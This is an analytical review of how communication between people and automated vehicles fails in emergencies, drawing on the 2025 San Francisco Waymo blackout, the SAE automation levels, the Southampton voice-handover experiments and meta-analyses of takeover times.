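# How communication between people and automated vehicles fails in emergencies, and how to measure it

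## What people and automated vehicles must tell each other, and three claims about emergencies

An automated vehicle is one whose software does some or all of the driving. The term covers both private cars that steer and brake while the driver watches and taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. All of them depend on messages between the vehicle and people, such as a chime that alerts a driver to take over or a police officer's wave that directs a car through a red light.

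These exchanges can fail. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, and one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes, mostly on hold, on the phone line that Waymo keeps for first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews). The figure comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state commission that regulates driverless taxi services. Episodes like this add to a wider concern that communication between people and automated vehicles fails most, or does most harm, when safety is at stake. "Emergency" here covers anything from a crash that blocks the lane a few seconds ahead to a blackout that lasts most of a day.

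### The people involved

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists many kinds of people who may need information from an automated vehicle, including cyclists and bystanders. The driver, the passenger, remote staff and first responders matter most in an emergency.

A driver has to know whether the software is driving and, if it is about to stop driving, how soon and why. The vehicle needs some sign that the driver is awake, watching the road and holding the wheel. A handover is a transfer of control and responsibility from one driver to another, human or machine. A takeover request is an automated vehicle's signal for its driver to resume control.

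Passengers have no role in operating the vehicle, but in a stopped car they need to know why it stopped, whether to stay inside and how to reach a human being. They may also need to report problems that the car's sensors may not have detected, such as smoke or a companion who has fallen ill.

Remote staff answer questions that the software cannot settle. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A distant employee looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This is remote assistance because the car still drives itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Waymo (2026), in its filing to the California commission, describes a similar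 exchange at traffic lights that have lost power. Its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation from staff and wait for an answer.

Unlike the other three parties, first responders never chose to deal with the vehicle and have urgent work elsewhere. They need it to stop, move or keep away, and to know whether it will. In San Francisco, according to SFMTA, firefighters begin with hand signals. If those fail, they try to reach the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can move the car by hand. Every step takes someone away from the fire, and the sequence shows that messages to a driverless car often go through remote staff. The firefighter and the car may therefore be competing for the same company's attention.

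### Levels of automation and the minimal risk condition

The level of automation determines who must answer a message. SAE International defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by the roles the design gives the human and the software.

At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, while the driver watches constantly and corrects its mistakes without waiting for an alert. At Level 3 the software does all the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the vehicle drives itself within set limits and doesn't need a person to take over, even when a component fails or it reaches the edge of those limits. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so a person in the driver's seat can be a passenger on the motorway and a driver again at the exit, and both the person and the vehicle have to keep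 track of that change.

The standard uses a fire alarm to explain the difference between watching and being available. People can respond to an alarm without having monitored it, and a Level 3 driver can respond to a takeover request in the same way. The driver should also notice an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, but a driver who has looked away isn't expected to spot a subtle one. After the request, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds". A safe handover therefore depends largely on the request going out in time and reaching someone able to act on it.

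Level 4 removes that dependence by requiring the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 vehicle may manage it in some circumstances, such as beside an empty hard shoulder, but cannot guarantee it. Vehicles can stop in different ways. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples: a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor may halt on the spot. Working papers for the new United Nations regulation, collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), refer instead to a "mitigated risk condition".

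The SAE definition concerns the risk of a crash. A car stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on can meet this definition and still block an ambulance. Level 4 thus relieves the driver of the duty to respond, but shifts some of the burden to whoever needs the road the car occupies.

### Why a driver who has stopped driving loses track

At Levels 2 and 3 a human still has to step in, but that person's knowledge of the road decays. *Identifying interaction types and functionality for automated vehicle virtual assistants* (Clark, Large and colleagues, 2023) describes how drivers pay less attention to lane position, speed and following distance as software takes them over, and drift "out of the loop". They lose situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is around them, understand what it means and anticipate what comes next. A driver who looks up from a book may see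 brake lights at once, yet not realise that the lane ahead is closed or foresee that the van alongside is about to merge.

Drivers reach this state differently at Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 driver is out of the loop by design. A Level 2 driver is required to keep watching, but the system seldom needs help, so the driver's attention wanders.

A takeover request therefore has to tell drivers about the traffic as well as get their attention, since an alert driver who knows nothing about the traffic is poorly prepared to steer through it. Takeover time, the time drivers need to respond, also varies widely. Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, cite an experiment in which it ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds when the request came with no time limit. They also point out that hospitals, air traffic control and power plants regard shift changes as a weak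 point for much the same reason, because the person arriving has been away from the task and has to rebuild a picture of it from what the person leaving passes on.

### What makes an exchange succeed

Research on handovers borrows from theories of human conversation. In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out one based on common ground, which is what both parties know and know that the other knows. Sending a message is not enough to create common ground. If a car displays "lane closed ahead", the driver may be looking at a phone. If the driver replies "lane closed, moving left" and the car's software registers the reply, they have enough common ground to proceed. Repeating a message to its sender is called a read-back.

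Common ground also saves effort, because people who share a lot of knowledge need to communicate less. A bus driver who has seen smoke and knows what firefighters usually want will understand a firefighter's single wave of the arm. Software has to work out the same meaning from the movement alone, or from whatever its designers foresaw.

The philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle, from 1975, concerns the messages themselves. Clark and colleagues apply its four maxims to handovers:

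- Quantity: give the listener enough information without overloading them. A takeover request that lists fuel level and outside temperature before the stopped lorry gives too much.
- Quality: keep to what is true and well supported. A dashboard icon that still shows steering assistance as active after it has dropped out is false.
- Relation: keep to what matters for the task. A stranded passenger who asks why the car has stopped gains nothing from a screen showing the fare.
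- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. Drivers cannot tell what is urgent if the same chime announces low washer fluid and a takeover request.

Researchers disagree about how far theories of human conversation apply to machines. Those who favour applying them argue that joint work has the same needs whoever takes part, including shared goals and a way to correct misunderstandings. That argument seems enough to justify using the theories to diagnose failures. But the theories do not measure how often exchanges with vehicles fail. Grice's maxims also have little bearing on a call that nobody answers, and clearer messages would not have shortened the dispatcher's 53 minutes.

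### Why emergencies might strain communication

When time is short, people may skip the confirming reply that would have exposed a misunderstanding. Their workload also rises. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite one experiment in which continuous explanations overloaded drivers, and others in which people wanted explanations mainly in risky or near-crash situations. People seem to want information most when they have the least attention to spare for it. Unfamiliar events make this worse because the parties start with little common ground and need more words to understand each other.

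Many people may also need the same channel at once. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's 911 operators took 3,978 calls, against a daily average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. SFMTA acknowledges that most of the 911 calls had nothing to do with automated vehicles, but the dispatchers handling them also had to telephone Waymo. Waymo reports that its cars' requests for confirmation began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm, and that staff took longer to answer them. Company representatives told a city hearing that the surge also delayed answers on the first responder line, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026).

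Cars usually run into trouble at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, many cars have the same problem at once. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 60 requests an hour. Waits stay short if 50 requests arrive each hour, but if 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 every hour until the surge ends, even though no single request is harder to understand.

Some factors can improve communication in an emergency. An urgent alarm is harder to miss than a routine notice, trained crews follow rehearsed procedures, and staff can answer emergency calls first. We cannot tell by reasoning about mechanisms whether these factors outweigh the ones that make communication worse.

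### Three claims that need separate evidence

The concern about emergencies combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The frequency claim is that communication between people and automated vehicles fails more often in emergencies. The harm claim is that each failure does more harm. The repair claim is that people have less time to notice and correct a failure.

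The frequency claim is about a rate, failures divided by attempts, so testing it requires a baseline of the same kind of exchange, counted in the same way, on ordinary days. A higher rate in emergencies would confirm the claim, and an equal or lower one would refute it. Such baselines are rare, but SFMTA provides something close to one, with 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout and six on the previous Saturday. However, these are incidents on the street, not failed exchanges, and the city does not know how many exchanges took place on either day. If people and vehicles exchanged seven times as many messages during the blackout, an unchanged failure rate could account for the whole increase. Under-reporting, on the other hand, would make the increase look smaller than it was, since city staff put their core duties ahead of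 paperwork that evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, who came close to stating the frequency claim when she said that Waymo's support system was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for disasters. Her judgment is informed, but it would still need to be confirmed by measurement.

Testing the cost claim means comparing the injury, damage or delay that followed similar failures in routine and emergency settings. Minutes lost are a poor measure of harm. During the blackout, stopped Waymo cars delayed one city transit vehicle by 41 minutes and an ambulance by 40, and few people would call those delays equally harmful. The claim also risks being true by definition, because harm is already close in an emergency, so it must refer only to the harm that the failed exchange added to what the emergency would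 have done anyway. Emergencies in which failures added little harm would be evidence against the claim. That could happen if a Level 4 car pulled off the road while its request for help went unanswered.

The repair claim depends on how long the parties take to detect and correct a failure and how long they have before it does harm. The claim holds if the margin between these two times is smaller in emergencies. It looks strongest at Level 3, where a driver who misreads a takeover request may have only seconds to discover the mistake. The blackout fits less well. A dispatcher on hold can tell within minutes that the exchange is failing, and this one stayed on the line for most of an hour because there were too few people to answer. Such evidence counts against the repair claim as stated, however bad the outcome.

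The expected harm from failed exchanges is *n* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *c*, where *n* is the number of exchanges, *p* is the share that fail, *r* is the share of failures that people repair in time, and *c* is the average harm from each unrepaired failure. Under the frequency claim *p* rises in an emergency, under the cost claim *c* rises, and under the repair claim *r* falls. *n* may also rise, which none of the claims covers. Suppose people repair 90 of every 100 failures in time on an ordinary day and only 50 in an emergency. The expected harm is then five times as high, even if *n*, *p* and *c* stay the same. An engineer who looked only at the harm might conclude that the messages had become less reliable and rewrite them, when an earlier warning would have helped more.

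## The Southampton experiment in which two drivers handed over control by voice

A driver taking over from an automated car has to catch up, much as staff do at a shift change, so researchers at the University of Southampton looked to shift work for models of the conversation between car and driver. For a doctoral thesis there, *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) reviewed 83 sources on handovers in hospitals, aviation, energy and other high-risk work, and identified 19 handover techniques.

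### How shift workers hand over

Two disasters explain the interest. On the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, one shift removed a safety valve from a pump, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this, which led to explosions. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a misunderstanding about which pipeline was filling which tank contributed to a major fire.

Each industry has its own precautions. British air traffic controllers work through the mnemonic PRAWNS, which begins with air pressure and the runways in use and ends with the status of each aircraft. The incoming controller listens on a headset before taking over, and the outgoing controller stays to watch for a while. Some flight crews settle who is flying by saying "you have control" and "I have control". Nuclear plant staff verify that the incoming operator correctly understands the state of the plant,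 and operators in space mission control commonly refuse to take over without a spoken update.

Of the 83 sources, 54 described standard procedures, usually checklists, as a useful technique, and 10 described read-back as one. These counts reflect what interests researchers more than what works. Some researchers Clark cites distrust rigid checklists, partly because they encourage a one-way recital. Staff who depart from a checklist for a good reason may also be blamed if something then goes wrong.

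The strongest evidence that a structured handover prevents harm comes from a hospital programme called I-PASS. According to Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half*, the letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In synthesis, the incoming doctor restates the information, which is similar to read-back but less strict.

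Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS among residents (doctors in specialist training) in the children's departments of nine hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They monitored handovers for six months, trained the residents for six months, then monitored for another six, according to Harvard Medical School. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3.

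The study had no comparison hospitals without the programme during the same months, so other improvements may explain part of the fall in errors. Healthier patients probably don't explain it, because unpreventable harm barely changed, from 3.0 events per 100 admissions before the programme to 2.8 after, according to Relias Media's *Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors*. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also combined the mnemonic with training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the habit going, so we can't tell how much the receiver's restatement contributed.

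Later studies also found that I-PASS improves handovers, but their findings on harm are less consistent. A follow-up at 32 hospitals found 47.1% fewer major adverse events related to handovers, according to Patient Safety Solutions. However, residents reported those events, as ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) explains, and they knew that their hospital had adopted the method. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handovers in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eight of the nine elements they checked had improved 18 months later, but readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly.

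*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies getting staff to follow the routine as the most evident weakness of I-PASS. This weakness matters more in a car, because a hospital can order its staff to follow a tedious procedure, while a car owner can stop using the automation. Clark points out that training also differs, since an American airline pilot needs 1,500 hours of flying, whereas Britain sets no minimum number of driving lessons.

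### Two drivers and two steering wheels

Clark, Stanton and Revell recruited 40 ordinary drivers, aged 18 to 61, to see how they would hand over control by voice, and paired each with a stranger. The pairs sat side by side in a Land Rover Discovery in a driving simulator, each person with a steering wheel and pedals. A curtain between the seats prevented them from communicating by gestures or glances. One person drove along a simulated motorway, playing the part of the automation, while the other read a magazine. Every minute or two, an experimenter tapped the driver on the shoulder to signal the start of a handover. The pair then talked, with no time limit, until the person reading pressed a button on the steering wheel to take control.

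Each pair did this 36 times, in six rounds of six. In the opening and closing rounds they could say whatever they liked. In between they followed four scripts, in an order that varied from pair to pair:

- Checklist with read-back: the person driving went through hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and the action to take, and the other person repeated the information.
- Checklist with guided questions: the person driving asked about the same items, such as what was in the left lane, and the other person had to look and answer.
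- Open questions: the person about to take over asked whatever seemed useful.
- Countdown: the person driving announced the handover and counted down from 60 seconds without describing the road. Volvo had shown a design like this in 2015.

Both checklists began with an instruction to put hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator. After each round the drivers filled in questionnaires on workload, usability and acceptance, and at the end they commented on the four scripts in their own words.

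### What the drivers kept and what they dropped

In 85% of handovers in the first round, one person announced the handover, the other agreed and nobody mentioned the road. By the last round, this share had fallen to 30%. People passed on an average of 0.39 kinds of information per handover in the first round and 1.6 in the last. Speed, other vehicles and lane position remained among the most common, and some pairs added topics not on the checklist, such as the weather. The share of handovers that mixed two or more methods rose from 4% to 25%.

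Drivers seem to say little at first because they have never had to brief anyone, and an hour or so of examples seems to change this. But every pair went through the scripts between the two free-form rounds, and no pair spent the same time just practising, so learning effects may have contributed, as Clark and colleagues accept. The drivers may also have repeated what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear, although they should then have used read-back too, and nobody did in either free-form round. In the second free-form round, drivers used guided questions mostly to check that the other person's hands and feet were in place. Some preferred to give all the information at once without asking for a reply.

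In the questionnaires, both checklists also scored worse than open questions and the countdown on workload and usability. Effect sizes (*r*) ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, where 0.5 is conventionally considered large. The two checklists did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, and neither did open questions and the countdown.

The written comments are more mixed than the scores. Nine called read-back frustrating, and one driver wrote that "Repeating back was annoying and time consuming". But nine comments also said read-back made the handover safer, the most for any method. Six comments praised the countdown's efficiency and none called it frustrating, but eight described it as unsafe and seven as stressful. One driver found the countdown easy but felt pressed to take over quickly and did not always check all the information. Ten comments praised open questions for letting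 drivers ask about what mattered to them.

The methods differed less in the driving that followed. With every method, speed dipped for about two seconds after a handover and then recovered. Over the first five seconds, however, the car moved sideways faster after guided questions than after read-back or open questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that this was because guided questions made drivers search the road for answers. If so, the search may have distracted them from steering, or they may have noticed more and been adjusting to it. The countdown did not differ significantly from any other method, despite the comments about safety. In steadily flowing motorway traffic, a driver who knows little about the road may still steer well enough.

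### Being liked and being understood

Drivers preferred the methods that reveal least about whether they have understood. If a car announces a lorry in the left lane and the driver hears "right lane", read-back lets the car correct the mistake when the driver repeats it. The countdown contains no message to mishear, but the driver may not know about the lorry. Open questions help only if the driver thinks to ask, and someone who doesn't suspect that a lane is closed has no reason to. Clark and colleagues raise this problem themselves.

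Read-back confirms only that the driver heard the words, because a driver can repeat "lorry on the left" without looking up. To answer a guided question, the driver has to find the lorry, so the answer would give the car better evidence of what the driver has seen. However, guided questions were among the least popular methods.

The experiment doesn't show which method leaves drivers best informed. The researchers recorded what people said, how they rated each method and how they drove, but did not test what the drivers knew about the road when they pressed the button. A few questions about nearby traffic at that moment would have been a more direct measure. Read-back has better support in medicine. Clark cites a 2014 experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which it improved the transfer of information in simulated clinical crises. Those crises are closer to an emergency than anything in the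 two-driver study, though the participants were clinical staff and not members of the public.

Confirming fewer items might ease the conflict. Drivers objected mainly to checking every item on a list, and nobody tried reading back only the most important one, such as "lane closed, moving left". That would take a few seconds and still expose the most dangerous misunderstanding.

Clark and colleagues also rated the scripts against Grice's maxims, but the two raters agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.464. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that one script satisfies the maxims better than another, but it doesn't affect the questionnaires, the driving data or the counts of what people said.

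### Four kinds of assistant and four kinds of driver

In 2024, Clark and colleagues returned to the closing free-form round to study how people had passed on information, as well as what information they had passed on. They drew on speech-act theory, which treats an utterance as an action, such as asking, advising or informing. Two analysts divided the talk in 120 handovers into stretches that could each stand as a complete turn, and assigned each stretch to one of eight types. For example, "There is a vehicle to your left" states a fact, and "Please turn left" gives advice. Their codings were reasonably consistent (Cronbach's alpha 0.78), and the analysts settled their differences by discussion.

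A clustering program then grouped handovers with a similar mix of speech acts, separately for the person playing the car and the person taking over. It produced four types for each role. The table lists each role's types by frequency, so two types in the same row did not necessarily occur together.

| Person playing the car | Share of handovers | Person taking over | Share of handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
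| Information Desk: describes the road, with or without a question | 39.2% | Coordinator: acknowledges messages and says when ready | 35.0% |
| Supervisor: advises when and how to take over, with some key facts | 32.5% | Perceiver: describes what he or she can see | 26.7% |
| Interrogator: quizzes the other person about the road | 17.5% | Inquirer: asks about the road and what comes next | 24.2% |
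| Converser: mixes all kinds of speech act | 10.8% | Silent Receiver: says little beyond being ready | 14.2% |

Clark and colleagues propose that a car could identify its driver's type and adapt its manner to match. The evidence for this is weak. Interrogators met Perceivers, who answer their questions, in only 3 of the 120 handovers, although one would expect that pairing. The types also describe single conversations. A person who said almost nothing in one handover may have asked several questions in the next, so the clusters don't show that drivers have a fixed style for a car to learn.

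The median handover took 13.5 seconds and four turns. A quarter took more than 22 seconds, and the longest took 72. These times run from the first word to the press of the button, so they are not comparable with takeover times that end at the first deliberate steering or braking input. Conversations with more turns took longer (*r* = 0.84). Information Desk handovers, which were more detailed, took a median of 19 seconds, roughly double that of the other types.

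From these figures Clark and colleagues infer that drivers may need about 13.5 seconds and four turns to rebuild sufficient situation awareness. That goes too far, since nobody measured situation awareness. The figures measure how long people talked before they felt ready, and some may have felt ready too soon. In their practical advice, the researchers are more cautious, recommending that designers plan for four to six turns in 14 to 22 seconds and end with a clear instruction to take control. In fog, when the sensors are failing, they favour the Supervisor's manner, which emphasises what to do.

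### Whether a voice can direct the driver's eyes

A spoken briefing would be more useful if it also made drivers look in the right place. *Directability, eye-gaze, and the usage of visual displays* (Clark, Stanton and Revell, 2019) tested whether one does, in another simulator, this time with a self-driving car that talked. Clark's thesis gives the details. Drivers played Tetris on a tablet for one or ten minutes while the car drove. A voice then asked them questions, five by default, about things like the colour of the vehicle in front or the remaining fuel. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked before they took over.

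Sixty percent of the questions were about the road ahead, 35% about the instrument panel and 5% about the head-up display, which shows information in the driver's view of the road. None were about the central console. The time drivers spent looking at each area followed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.71. Clark and colleagues concluded that spoken guidance effectively directed drivers' gaze.

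The design doesn't justify such a firm conclusion. People who are about to drive look mostly at the road anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group that took over without being questioned. The same drivers also looked mainly at the road in the minute after the handover, when no voice was guiding them. A better test would ask some drivers about the left lane and others about the right, then check whether each group looked toward the lane it was asked about. The sample was also smaller than planned, because poor eye-tracking left usable data from only 30 of 65 drivers.

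If a driver answered too few questions correctly, the car gave an extra warning and then handed over control anyway. Checking a driver's understanding protects people only if the car can act on a bad result, for instance by driving on for a while or stopping safely. A Level 3 car may not be able to do either in an emergency.

### What carries over to emergencies

Every handover in the two-driver experiment was routine. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some of these conversations would take longer than an emergency allows. About three-quarters of the handovers took nine seconds or longer, so most would not have finished in time if the car could keep driving for only nine seconds. People in danger would presumably talk faster than the drivers in the simulator, who had no reason to hurry.

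The timings also bear on the repair claim, that people in an emergency have less time to notice and correct a failed exchange. The median turn took four seconds. If a driver reads back the wrong lane, a correction and a second read-back add two turns, or about eight seconds. That delay is manageable in a routine handover but may be too long in an urgent one. However, this estimate comes from calm conversations, and no one has observed drivers making such repairs under pressure. The experiment neither supports nor weakens the frequency claim, because the Southampton researchers did not count misunderstandings.

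Using people as stand-ins for the car probably made the conversations easier than they would be with a real automated car. A human partner can cope with a mumbled or half-finished question. The person taking over had also been driving a minute or two earlier and still had a fair idea of the traffic, whereas a real Level 3 driver might have been reading for an hour. Most importantly, the person playing the car could always see the road. A real car may ask for help because its sensors can't interpret what is ahead, and then it has little reliable information to pass on.

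People may also take risks less seriously in a simulator because they are not in danger. Even in a simulator, having a passenger does not guarantee a smooth handover. RAC Foundation's *How will drivers and passengers interact in future automated vehicles?* (2024) describes a University of Nottingham study in which 17 drivers of a simulated Level 3 car each brought a passenger. The passengers encouraged them to keep an eye on the road, but all the drivers generally controlled the car poorly in the ten seconds after taking over.

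The Southampton work came closest to an emergency in the final experiment of Clark's thesis, in which 46 drivers tried three interfaces. The first was basic, with a coloured light, beeps and brief spoken prompts. The second added a head-up display and an assistant called Steeri, which spoke in full sentences. The third also let drivers ask Steeri questions before taking over, and a researcher chose the answers from a control room. In the emergency handovers, the car told drivers to watch the road, and the automation cut out one to ten seconds later.

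Drivers made slightly larger steering movements with the basic interface than with either version of Steeri, which may mean that they had less control. The movements did not differ significantly between routine and emergency handovers. The interface that took questions was the first choice of 29 of the 46 drivers, but they could ask it questions only in routine handovers. In the emergencies, Steeri gave instructions and the driver acted on them. The experiment therefore offers some support for fuller warnings, but no evidence on whether conversation helps when time is short.

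## Takeover requests and the time a driver needs to respond

In the last of the Southampton experiments, the automation cut out one to ten seconds after it warned the driver. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly people can look up, make sense of the road and act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles to find out how long drivers need, how long they get and whether that is enough.

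### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h in a lane that a crash has blocked, and its driver is reading. The takeover has six steps:

1. System limit: the car detects something it cannot handle. Here it is a crash, but it could also be missing lane markings or the end of the stretch where the feature works.
2. Request: the car sounds a chime, lights up a symbol or vibrates the seat. The time budget, which is the time left until the car can no longer drive safely, starts to run.
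3. Attention: the driver looks up from the book.
4. Understanding: the driver sees that the lane is blocked, checks the mirrors and decides whether to brake or change lanes.
5. First deliberate input: the driver steers or brakes. Researchers usually count a turn of the steering wheel of more than 2 degrees, or a press of the brake pedal of more than 10%. Takeover time ends here.
6. Stable control: the driver holds the lane and speed as well as someone who has been driving all along.

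The steps overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. Takeover time also leaves out the last step, which can take much longer than the others, so a driver who responds within three seconds may still be steering badly half a minute later. *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant* (Mahajan, Large and colleagues) summarises a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues in which drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to recover after the automation stopped.

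Some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues excluded these studies from their analysis of takeover times. They cite two experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet in place hardly changed with the traffic situation, which suggests that the movement is close to a reflex.

Hands on the wheel do not show that a driver understands a takeover request. In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues had 17 drivers read a magazine in a simulator until the car asked them to take over because a second set of lane markings had appeared ahead. One driver took hold of the wheel but never switched the automation off, so the car kept driving through the whole stretch. Another switched the automation off while still holding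 the magazine. If a car treats a hand on the wheel as acceptance and stops driving, it may leave nobody in control.

A driver's first deliberate input is better evidence that they have understood the situation, but a startled driver can brake before knowing what the danger is. To find out what drivers have understood, researchers have to ask them or track where they look.

### How long drivers take

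Most of the figures in this field come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Each of the 520 data points is the average for a group of drivers under one set of conditions, although Liang and colleagues describe them as takeover cases, so individual drivers vary more than the range suggests.

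The longest time, about 20 seconds, comes from an experiment in which the takeover request started a 60-second countdown. The drivers weren't struggling to respond, and they used only about a third of the time available.

Takeovers in real cars look faster. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, in which the mean time was 1.14 seconds overall and ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. This is a reason not to apply simulator results directly to the road, but it does not mean that ordinary owners would respond in about a second. If the drivers were professional testers watching for trouble, as is usual when manufacturers test automation, their task was closer to Level 2 than to Level 3. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car, so there is little direct evidence about ordinary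 drivers on real roads.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is the best way to see what makes drivers respond faster or slower.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
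| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is better supported, and it complicates results across the field. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had recently practiced. An owner whose car has not requested a takeover in months is more like a participant on the first attempt, who takes about a second longer.

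A handheld device slows a takeover mostly because the driver has to put it down and move their arms to the wheel, which takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead.

The evidence on age is mixed. In *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, Li and colleagues tested 76 drivers and found that older people took longer to respond. Liang and colleagues report the means as 4.33 seconds for older drivers and 3.61 for younger ones when both had been reading. Körber and colleagues (2016) found no significant difference, and neither did Zhang and colleagues across six studies. Older people have slower reactions, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other activities.

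### Time pressure makes drivers faster and less careful

Takeover time depends on how quickly drivers choose to respond as well as how quickly they can. Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 3.95 seconds when there was no collision to avoid or the driver had at least 15 seconds. The mean fell to 2.25 seconds when a collision was eight seconds away or less.

Takeover times vary widely when drivers have no deadline. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) experiment, self-paced takeovers took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of 4.56 seconds. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that drivers without time pressure typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those under pressure, depending on what they were doing before. A long self-paced time may mean that the driver checked the mirrors and adjusted the seat before taking over,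 as a careful driver should.

People under pressure save time partly by skipping such checks. In *Take over*, Gold, Dambock and colleagues (2013) gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds before their car reached an obstacle. With less time, reactions were "faster but generally worse in quality". According to Liang and colleagues, mean takeover time was 2.10 seconds when drivers had five seconds and 2.89 when they had seven. Mahajan and colleagues add that drivers with less time braked excessively and checked their mirrors less.

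The drivers with a five-second budget reacted 0.8 seconds sooner than those with seven seconds, but were still worse off because this recovered less than half of the two seconds they lost. At 120 km/h, or about 33 metres per second, a driver with five seconds has 2.9 seconds left after the first input, or 97 metres of road. A driver with seven seconds has 4.1 seconds left, or 137 metres. Unless the driver swerves, avoiding a stationary obstacle takes a steady deceleration of about 5.7 m/s² in the first case and 4.1 m/s² in the second.

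Drivers also notice more when they have more time to respond. Mahajan and colleagues summarise two experiments that tracked whether drivers looked at hidden hazards, meaning places from which danger might emerge. In one, drivers with six seconds looked at more of them than drivers with four. In the other, drivers with eight or twelve seconds noticed them about as well as people who had been driving manually.

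This evidence supports the repair claim. A driver who misreads a request and steers towards the wrong lane could notice the mistake by checking the mirror, but people skip this check when they hurry. In the five-second case, even a driver who looks has less than three seconds to correct the error.

A short takeover time is therefore also a poor target for designers. Zhang and colleagues note that short times typically occur in urgent situations and can be a sign of danger. They recommend giving drivers more time, through sensors that see further ahead or messages between vehicles, rather than inventing new signals that might slightly reduce the average takeover time.

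### Why averages mislead

If a takeover request allows only as much time as the average driver needs, much slower drivers won't have enough time to respond. Takeover times have a long tail because everyone needs at least a fraction of a second to respond, but some people take many times longer than average.

In Körber and colleagues' study, younger drivers in heavy traffic took a mean of 3.52 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. A designer who looked only at the mean might overestimate the margin that five seconds leaves.

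To estimate the tail, assume that the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for reaction times because it is skewed in the same way. With mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, its two parameters are:

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = ln(1 + 1.17²/3.52²) ≈ 0.105, so σ ≈ 0.324

μ = ln(*m*) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.206

The share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is the share of a standard normal distribution above (ln *t* − μ)/σ. For five seconds that value is about 1.25, so about 11% of drivers need longer. For seven seconds it is about 2.29, so about 1.1% do. If a fleet made 100,000 takeover requests a year, about 1,100 would go to drivers who needed more than seven seconds just to make their first input.

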